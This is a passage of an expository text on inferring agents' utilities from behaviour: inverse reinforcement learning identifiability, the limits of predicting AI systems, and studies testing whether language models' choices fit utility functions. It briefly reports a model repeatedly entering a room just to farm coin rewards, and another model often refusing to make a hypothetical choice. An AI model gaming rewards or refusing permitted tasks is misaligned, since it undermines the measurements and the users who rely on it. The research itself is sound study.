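None of this matters for predicting what the agent will do in the surroundings where it was observed, but it matters once the surroundings change. The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this can reveal about an agent that plans perfectly and whose rewards depend only on where it is. They distinguish reward functions that predict the same behavior only in the environments observed so far from those that predict the same behavior in every environment because they differ only in their unit and zero point.

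In one example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little and pass through it whenever y lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls reveals that it values y. Another arrangement shows how much it values y, because the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 away.

If the experimenter can decide where every action leads, a few environments are enough. She first pairs up the places and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other place in the pair, so that it ends up at the one it prefers. All the pairs fit into a single environment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best place. A similar series finds the worst. Then, at every remaining place, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble between the best place and the worst. This is Marianne's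 choice between a pineapple and a gamble on bread, offered for all the places at once. The experimenter adjusts the probabilities until she finds where the agent is indifferent between each place and its gamble. With 100 places and a precision of one hundredth, she needs about 7 environments for the best place, 7 for the worst and 7 for the gambles.

Even this procedure can't exclude the constant reward function, because an agent that cares about nothing might behave in any way. It also requires a degree of control that most experimenters lack, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of the many variants they tried still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. They proposed choosing each new maze to exclude as many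 of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case, and proved that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that follow the noisy choice rule. In a single environment with n situations and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The choice frequencies provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because they must sum to 1 in each situation. The n missing numbers are the values of being in each situation. Whatever values the investigator picks, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. She can't tell from the behaviour which values are right, because a choice reflects the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next.

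Comparing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can distinguish the old rewards from the shaped ones. Let x be the reward for going from A to B, y the reward for going from B to the goal, and z the reward for taking the direct road. With β = 1, the log-odds of an agent taking the road through B are x + γy − z. Under the old rewards of 0, 10 and 3, the log-odds are 6 for a patient agent (γ = 0.9) and −1 for an impatient one (γ = 0.2). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.7y = 7, so y is 10, and substituting this into either equation shows that z is 3 more than x. Shaped rewards of 3.6, 6 and 3 also give the patient agent log-odds of 6, but they give the impatient one 1.8 instead of −1.

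Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of dynamics (rules for where actions lead), identify the reward function up to an added constant. The theorem has several conditions:

- Both agents have the same reward function and choose by the noisy rule, and the investigator knows how noisy they are.
- She knows both policies, both discount factors and both sets of dynamics.
- The two environments are "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that the actions differ enough in where they lead for the equations to have one solution.

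If the equations are close to having more than one solution, small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the inferred rewards. The requirement that the two agents share a reward function is also hard to check, since the reward function is what the investigator is trying to find.

Changing the dynamics helps only if rewards attach to actions. Suppose a left turn at A used to lead to B and now leads straight to the goal. If the new rewards give 4 for the left turn itself, an agent with those rewards will turn left, because the direct road brings 3, whereas an agent with the old rewards will keep to the direct road. But if the 4 was for getting from A to B, the left turn is now just another way from A to the goal. It is worth 3 under both sets of rewards, so the agent's choice doesn't show which set it has. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification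 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow rewards to depend on where an action leads, and point out that the analysis by Cao and colleagues misses structure that appears only in that case.

An investigator can use a deadline instead of a second agent. As the deadline approaches, fewer future rewards remain, so an agent's choices depend more on the immediate ones. Cao and colleagues show that an investigator can identify one agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it under a deadline, if the rewards stay the same throughout, the investigator knows the reward for the final situation, and the environment offers enough variety.

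### When the agent's mistakes are unknown

All these remedies assume that the agent chooses well or makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward function into a policy and introduces any mistakes. They also assume the investigator knows the entire policy, so she can predict what the person will do in every situation and more observation won't help her. She still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

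Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. So whatever someone does to help the agent, under some reward function that she can't rule out, she will fall short of the best course of action by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

An investigator would naturally respond by preferring the simplest explanation, as she did with the tailor-made utility functions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Here are five explanations for a courier that always takes the careful route:

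| Planner | Reward function | How to help the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | 1 for each intact parcel | Pack the parcels in foam |
| Ignores rewards and follows the policy | 0 for everything | Nothing helps or harms it |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy | Let it carry on |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy | Stop it |
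| Plans well, but for the worst result | −1 for each intact parcel | Break the parcels |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three rows degenerate pairs. A preference for short programs doesn't exclude them. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can be turned into a program for it with one extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A programmer can build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines to that shortest program, so these pairs are always close to the minimum length. Penalising slow programs as well doesn't help, since a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy.

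In the last row, the reward function has its sign reversed and the planner aims for the lowest reward. These two changes leave behaviour the same and make the description only slightly longer, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite.

The final premise is that the explanation we would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate: in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account has to include the size of each error. The policy shows what people pay but not which part of the price is a mistake. People from different cultures, or even the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a mistake.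 Nobody has yet found a simple way to extract a reasonable account from behaviour.

The argument is weakest here, because an explanation can contain more information than the policy without being longer than the shortest program that produces the policy. For example, the shortest program that prints a million digits of π probably calculates π, so it also contains the information about where the digits come from. Similarly, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might run her real planner on her real reward function. The argument also seems to prove too much, since the same reasoning would imply that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions. There is a degenerate pair in that case too, in which the starting conditions list everything that ever happens and the laws do nothing.

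The step about reversed signs survives these objections, but it's less decisive than it looks. An investigator who halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit of length, and who needs 10 bits to reverse both signs, starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the unreversed version. These odds depend on the programming language in which the hypotheses are written, and no observation of the agent can change them, although they would satisfy most people.

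### Do modest assumptions suffice?

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough to infer an agent's values from its choices. Three modest assumptions rule out every absurd row in the table: the agent cares about something, it cares about the results of its actions rather than the actions themselves, and it does better than chance by its own standards.

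Modest assumptions rule out absurd explanations of a person's choices but can leave more than one plausible explanation. A woman who smokes every day and says she wants to stop may value smoking more than her health and be planning well, or she may value her health more and be giving in to temptation. Both explanations satisfy all three assumptions. To choose between them, an investigator has to decide how strong temptation is or how far to trust what the woman says, and either decision assumes something about her values, which the investigator was trying to find out.

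*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Skalse and Abate, describes two ways to supply the rest. Researchers can add detail about human failings by hand, as Evans and colleagues did for false beliefs and temptation, or they can learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the rewards in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties. People do judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. If so, a method for inferring human preferences would need those assumptions built in.

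Looking inside the agent may also help. In an example from the paper, Alice holds two kings in a poker game against Bob, and only a pair of tens in his hand would beat her. Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, and be trying to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a program, an investigator could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

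### A slightly wrong model of the planner

An investigator's model of the planner will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate study how far this can throw off the rewards she infers. Her method finds a reward function that would have produced the observed policy if her model were right. They call the model robust to a given error if every reward function she could find this way is within a chosen distance of the true one, using a distance that ignores potential shaping. The definition also requires that she stay within that distance when her model is right, and that the agent never do anything her model rules out. They derive the exact conditions for robustness and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

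For example, a hypothetical courier follows the noisy choice rule with β = 1 and regards a late delivery as 1 worse than a punctual one and driving into the river as 14 worse. It would choose the river over a punctual delivery about once in 1.2 million runs. If a fault makes it choose at random on 1% of runs, no choice frequency changes by more than half a percentage point, but it now chooses the river over a punctual delivery 0.5% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know about the fault would calculate a gap of ln(0.995/0.005), or about 5.3, instead of 14.

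If the courier then has to choose between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 10% risk of the river, she'll predict that it prefers the gamble, because she puts the gamble's penalty at 0.53, against roughly 1 for being late. The gamble's true penalty for the courier is 1.4, so it prefers to be late. Rare choices give the most evidence about what the agent wants to avoid, and a small error in the model distorts that evidence most.

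Skalse and Abate also examine errors in parameters such as the discount factor. If an agent's true discount factor is 0.95 and the investigator assumes 0.9, she will overestimate a reward twenty steps away by a factor of about three, since (0.95/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 2.95.

These results show what can go wrong, but not how large the error usually is. Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of the planner can produce large errors but that the errors shrink as the models improve. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that being wrong about which options were available is sometimes catastrophic. For instance, an investigator who doesn't know that the fast route was closed will take every careful run as evidence of a preference.

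### Unknown beliefs

An investigator who knows an agent's utility function may still be unable to predict what it will do, because she doesn't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much uncertainty this leaves. They assume that an AI system picks whatever it expects to yield the most utility, that observers can see this utility, and that the AI is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the environment where it was trained. But observers can't see the AI's model of why those results occur.

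In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, and 40% of patients naturally have level 1. With treatment 1, 60% of patients do well, compared with 40% with treatment 0, so the AI chooses treatment 1. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

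In the training data, patients who both have level 1 naturally and do well make up 40% of the total with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The data can't show how the 60% of patients who don't have level 1 naturally would fare if a drug moved them to it. Perhaps all of them would do well, or none, so the AI may believe that treatment 1 would succeed in anything from 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in anything from 20% to 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and that of treatment 0 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so observers can't exclude either decision.

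Bellot and colleagues give two complete causal models that match the training data exactly. An AI with the first model expects success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0 after the drug. An AI with the second expects 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0. An observer who saw the switch might well conclude that the AI's goal had changed, although its utility function had stayed the same.

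The bounds get wider if observers know less:

| What observers know | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the training environment are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
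| The AI knows that something has changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

An advantage of −1 is the lowest possible, so in the last case the observed behaviour contains no information about what the AI will do. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds for any such unspecified change. They also prove that observers can never establish from an AI's behaviour alone that it intends to be unfair, because whatever it does, it may believe that the people it treats would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group.

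Prediction is easier when the new conditions were common in training. If 90% of patients had naturally had level 1, only 10% of the outcomes after the drug would be unknown, and observers could tell which treatment the AI prefers whenever the two treatments' recorded successes at level 1 differed by more than 10 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues also show that the bounds tighten if the AI is grounded in several environments, or if observers know something about its causal model. In the medical example, grounding the AI in an environment where the drug has fixed patients' blood pressure would remove the uncertainty, but observers would then need data from the situation they wanted to predict.

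## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

An investigator can put thousands of questions to a language model, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. She can then check whether the model's choices are consistent enough for a simple utility function to describe them, which she would usually have to assume about a person or a courier robot. Researchers who have run such checks disagree about the result, partly because they have different ideas of what counts as consistent.

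### The forced-choice procedure

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a procedure that later critics have borrowed. They started with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The procedure then has five steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It has to answer with a single letter.
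2. Ask the same question ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times. The share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome is an estimate of how likely the model is to choose it.
3. Repeat this for other pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seem close in utility and that have appeared in few comparisons so far.
4. Fit a random utility model to the answers.
5. Use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on randomly selected pairs that played no part in the fit.

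The swap in step 2 deals with models that favour a position or a letter. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome 10 times out of 20, so it appears to be indifferent. Without the swap, it would appear to have a strong preference for whatever came first. A model that weighs the outcomes and finds them equally good would have the same pooled share, so an investigator should also look at the two orders separately.

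The random utility model in step 4 is a probit model in which the utility of each outcome has its own mean μ and variance σ² and is independent of the others. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a kayak has a mean of 0.6, a coffee mug has a mean of −0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances are 2, this drops to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

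The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues needed only 8,965 of them, about 7%, to estimate the 1,000 means and variances. Held-out accuracy, the result of step 5, is the share of new pairs for which the fitted utilities correctly predict which outcome the model chose more often. It counts a 55% preference the same as a 95% preference, so it doesn't measure how well the utilities predict the strength of preferences.

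### Evidence that the choices fit

Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of its held-out choices. In the conference version of the paper, utilities fitted to a program that answers at random predicted 50.3% of its choices. The 1,000 adjustable numbers therefore can't produce a good score from noise.

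GPT-4o was also decisive, giving its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on the average pair. The random program averaged 58.7%, which is more than half because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a cycle like the stamp collector's. Answering by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets, since two of the eight ways to answer three questions are cyclic.

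*Utility Engineering* claims that coherent values emerge as models grow. Held-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. But exam scores measure capability more than size, and a weak model may answer inconsistently because it doesn't understand the outcomes. Some of the trend could therefore reflect better understanding rather than more coherent preferences.

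Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices involving uncertain outcomes. They compared the utility of a gamble, estimated from a model's choices, with the average utility of the gamble's prizes. The gap between the two was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). The trend was weaker but still present when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by the model's estimates of their chances.

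They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing among many paintings, but even at best the fitted utilities leave more than a third of the answers unexplained.

Choices over time fit a utility function less neatly. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, a constant discount factor described its choices poorly. A hyperbolic curve, in which a reward n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its immediate value, described them well. People tend to discount this way too. An agent that reapplies such a curve each month can reverse its preferences just by waiting. With k = 0.1, it takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, because the later payment is worth about $940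 to it. If both payments are delayed by another two years, it prefers the $1,500, because that is worth $375 to it and the $1,000 is worth $294. Its choices on any one day are consistent, but the reward function with a fixed γ doesn't describe them.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the utility of each outcome from a model's internal activations. The probes did little better than chance on a model with a billion parameters, but on larger models they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This is some evidence for the mechanistic reading of the claim that a model has a utility function, although a probe can find information that the model never uses when it chooses.

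### Improving an option and checking the choice

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices and still fail on slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested for this by changing one of the two options in a comparison. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after a change that really improves A.

The researchers built "ladders" of seven statements, each with a statement from *Utility Engineering* in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A language model wrote the ladders after being given an example in which a generator goes from poor to excellent quality. The researchers left out outcomes with no obvious better version, such as time spent on a particular film. A second language model then judged the statements in pairs, one step at a time and all together, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders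 that passed all these checks.

Each model then chose between each statement on each ladder and the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. This gives a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and comparison statement, or 3,000 curves per model across the 100 ladders. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls as the statement improves, so even a drop from 10 wins out of 20 to 9 fails.

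Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 model configurations, and on average 59.5% of the curves passed. The table shows results for some of these configurations, with reasoning (text the model writes to work through a question before answering) switched off and on. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant ordered trend.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
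|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent and that coherence doesn't grow with capability. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, most of all the smallest, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

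The models clearly responded to the improvements. When the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the ladder data, a statement's position on its ladder helped predict choices in the other 20%. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the formula gave that choice a higher probability in the first trial about 92% of the time. With the positions shuffled, it did so 66% of the time. When the models directly compared statements from the same ladder, they put them in the intended order 97.3% of the time.

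Ajayi and colleagues regard this last result as proof that the failures are contradictions within the models. A model ranks the fifth statement above the fourth but chooses it less often against the same alternative. That is a real inconsistency, but it may be small, because two statements can be easy to rank against each other and still have nearly equal chances of being chosen over a third. For example, most people would take $110 over $100 every time, yet raising an offer from $100 to $110 will hardly change how often they prefer it to a weekend away.

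When the chances are nearly equal, small disturbances can reverse their order. Suppose a noisy chooser picks the fourth statement over the alternative 50% of the time and the fifth 55% of the time. In 20 independent trials of each, the fifth statement will win fewer times than the fourth in nearly a third of cases, even though the chooser is following a utility function. The researchers reduced this sort of randomness by setting the models' temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, to 0. The remaining dips are probably due more to the wording of particular statements, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest.

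The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always answers "A" would choose the ladder statement in 10 of 20 trials at every step and get a perfect score. A model that always rejects the ladder statement would also get a perfect score, although always rejecting it may be reasonable if the alternative is the end of a famine. Opus 4.6 scored highest on strict monotonicity, but its curves were notably flat and it had the smallest share of significant trends. Its high score may therefore come partly from lopsided comparisons that no step on the ladder could change. For the same reason, the differences between models in the first two columns are hard to interpret without the other two.

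Scores also varied by subject. Among models with reasoning off, 68% of the curves for ladders about life and species passed, compared with 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce disagreements in their training data about contested subjects. But the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few awkward statements could explain the gap.

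### Repeating and rewording the question

A model might also answer one version of a question consistently but give different answers to another version. Mazeika and colleagues translated their outcomes into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, changed the labels and placed the question after long, unrelated programming material. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the overall ranking is stable. Many close comparisons could still have reversed, because the correlation can stay high when a list includes outcomes as different as a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact.

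Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave leading language models survey questions about cultural values, and the models' responses varied greatly with the format of the questions and answers. How well a model matched a culture on some topics also didn't reliably predict how well it matched on others. An investigator who had used only one format could have mistaken the effect of that format for a value the model held.

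Newer models seem steadier, at least on simple gambles. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, the certain payment a model treats as equal to the gamble. A lower certainty equivalent means the model is more risk-averse.

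They tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. For these models they kept the wording fixed and varied four things: the format of the answer, the order of the options, whether the model saw all the payments together or in separate conversations, and whether they told it to explain its thinking first. The certainty equivalents varied less in newer generations and larger models, with a few exceptions among the smaller models.

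The answers also moved towards risk neutrality. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for the full-size GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. This is presumably because the certain payments were whole numbers, so a model that takes 10 tokens but refuses 9 appears to switch halfway between them.

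Mikaelson and colleagues tested rewording on only four recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 37 rewritten versions of the prompt that kept its content and 31 that added a detail, such as a financial advisor who would review the answer. After they excluded the most deviant fifth of each group, the certainty equivalents stayed within 0.004 tokens of each other for three of the models. For Opus 5, they spread over 0.86 tokens for the rewritten prompts and 0.91 for those with added details. Its certainty equivalent also shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the payments together or separately. A larger number means less stability on the paper's measure, although the text calls Opus 5 the more stable model.

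Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more stable because they are more likely to calculate the expected number of tokens for each option and pick the larger. If so, their stability reveals little about what else they value, because a model that applies the same formula to money, computer chips and legal risks may be treating each question as arithmetic. Its choices fit a utility function for this game, but they may not fit one for anything else. Opus 5 responded more to the subject of the gamble, which could be a defect or a sign that it took the stakes into account.

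Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose, which raises a different problem. If investigators drop these refusals from the data, the remaining choices may look orderly even though the model's preferences aren't complete. If they count each refusal as a choice of the safe option, they may overstate the model's aversion to risk.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the conflict between the two main results comes from how strict their tests are. Mazeika and colleagues drew their held-out pairs at random from 500 very different outcomes, so many of the choices were easy to predict. Ajayi and colleagues compared neighbouring versions of one outcome, arranged as a ladder, and counted the whole curve as a failure if it dipped once. Suppose each of a ladder's six steps goes the right way with a probability of 92%, independently of the others. Then 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of the curves would pass.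 The 92% comes from GPT-4o's held-out accuracy, which measures something else, but the calculation shows that equally orderly choices can score near 60% on the ladders and above 90% on random pairs.

The groups also mean different things by coherence. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree and expect one set of utilities to predict most of a model's choices. Ajayi and colleagues want every improvement to an option to count in its favour, because they are concerned with whether people can trust a model in untested situations. Mikaelson and colleagues measure how little a model's answers change when irrelevant details change. A model could satisfy any one of these requirements and fail the others.

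The studies disagree about scale partly because they tested different models. *Utility Engineering* includes very small models that can barely do the task, and coherence could rise steeply among those and then level off. Ajayi and colleagues mostly tested later and stronger models, and six of their 16 configurations belong to the GPT-5.4 family. They note that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Mikaelson and colleagues found that larger and newer OpenAI models were more stable, but they used a task where calculation gives a steady answer.

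Some of the disagreement is still about how the models behave. Nobody has shown that utilities fitted to one set of outcomes predict how a model will respond to small improvements in them. An investigator could test this by fitting the random utility model to part of the ladder data and checking whether it predicts the preferences in the rest, including their strength. She would need to use the same models as the original test and the same temperature of 1. Until then, it's safer to say that a utility function summarises large models' broad preferences well but is unreliable for fine distinctions.

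### What models say and what they choose to do

All these choices are hypothetical, in that the model doesn't receive what it chooses. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did in a simple virtual environment. The researchers wanted to find ways to measure the welfare of AI systems, assuming that welfare is tied to having one's preferences satisfied.

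The researchers first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using each of three open prompts 100 times. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 kept returning to consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 often mentioned AI and creativity. The researchers then built four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on that model's favourite topics. The letters in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or harsh criticism of the model. After a tour of the rooms, the model could move between them, read letters or wait.

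When movement was free, Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters per session on its favourite topics and about 2 of each other kind. Sonnet 4 read 9.8 on its favourite topics and at most 3.1 of any other kind. Sonnet 3.7 showed no such preference, since 26% of the letters it read were on its favourite topics and random choice would give 25%.

The researchers then borrowed a method from animal research, in which an animal has to give something up to get what it seems to want. In one condition, after the model had read four letters, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the favourite room but only 2 to enter the room with criticism. In another, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. The table gives the average number of letters the model read in these two rooms over ten sessions.

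| Model | With entry costs: favourite topics | With entry costs: criticism | With entry rewards: favourite topics | With entry rewards: criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Choosing criticism for a reward is consistent with a stated preference for philosophy, just as a person who prefers reading novels may still proofread contracts for money. If a model's utility is its liking for a room plus a fixed value for each coin, it should choose criticism whenever 18 extra coins are worth more to it than the difference in how much it likes the two rooms.

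In the other condition, the model pays 20 coins to visit the favourite room and 2 to visit the critical one, so choosing the favourite room also leaves it 18 coins worse off. The same utility function should therefore favour the same room in both conditions. Opus 4 read more letters on its favourite topics than critical letters in both, though only slightly more when letters earned coins. Sonnet 3.7 read slightly more letters on its favourite topics when letters cost coins, but more than twice as many critical letters when letters earned coins. A fixed value per coin therefore doesn't describe Sonnet 3.7's behaviour well.

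But the experiment wasn't a clean test of that function. The researchers never told the models what the coins were for. In the cost condition, a model received 200 coins and could stay in a room after paying once, so it didn't need to save them. Sonnet 4 failed to account for this and sometimes paid to enter a room without reading anything there. In the reward condition, some models went in and out of the critical room just to collect coins, and Sonnet 4 earned 1,162 of them in one session. Letter counts from such sessions are weak evidence of which room the model preferred, because it was mainly collecting coins.

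A mismatch between words and actions shows that at least one assumption behind the comparison is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Sonnet 3.7 may have no stable preference among topics, or it may be unable to report the one it has. It may also have treated the environment as a job to finish. In trial runs, when the researchers told it that there were 80 letters, it took this as an instruction to read all of them. An agent that strongly preferred one topic would still read everything if it believed somebody had asked it to. For such reasons, Tagliabue and Dung give less weight to a failure to find agreement than to agreement.

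Some caution is also needed when Opus 4's answers and its choice of letters agree, because training could have given it the manner of someone fascinated by consciousness, which would affect both. That would still be a stable preference on the descriptive reading, since it predicts behaviour in a new setting. But the agreement would be weaker evidence that anything inside the model assigns a value to the topic, because the answers and choices would share a cause.

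Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's forced choices imply it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although when asked directly it may deny valuing people from some countries more than others. They take the choices to reveal its implicit values. The denial may well be a product of training, but forced choices can also mislead. A model that considers all lives equal still has to pick an option, and if it always breaks the tie in the same direction, the result looks the same as a preference.

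The figure of ten to one is also sensitive to small errors. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((difference in b)/a). With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 in b means ten to one. If a change of wording lowered or raised that difference by 0.7, the rate would become about five or twenty to one. Investigators who report such a rate should therefore estimate it separately for each wording and each order of the options.

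## Changing what actions bring about and watching the response

Packing the courier's parcels in foam removes its reason to take the careful route, because they will arrive intact anyway. More generally, an investigator can test an agent by breaking the link between an action and one of its effects, making sure the agent knows, and watching whether it still takes the action. The test doesn't change the agent's utilities.

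Suppose the courier robot gains 2 from an intact parcel and loses 1 from the extra time on the careful route. Without foam, parcels always break on the cobbles, so the careful route is better by 1, and with β = ln 4 the robot takes it on 80% of runs. With foam, parcels survive either route, so the careful route is worse by 1 and the robot should take it on only 20% of runs. A robot following an instruction to take the careful route with probability 0.8 would still take it on 80%. If the investigator sees 8 fast runs out of 10 with foam, the likelihood ratio is 4,096 in favour of the robot that values intact parcels.

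### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug would, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

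In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens when p or q changes.

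| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds should choose left if only one number changes, and right if both do. The last row is a useful check because a mouse that just headed for the more likely side would choose left there.

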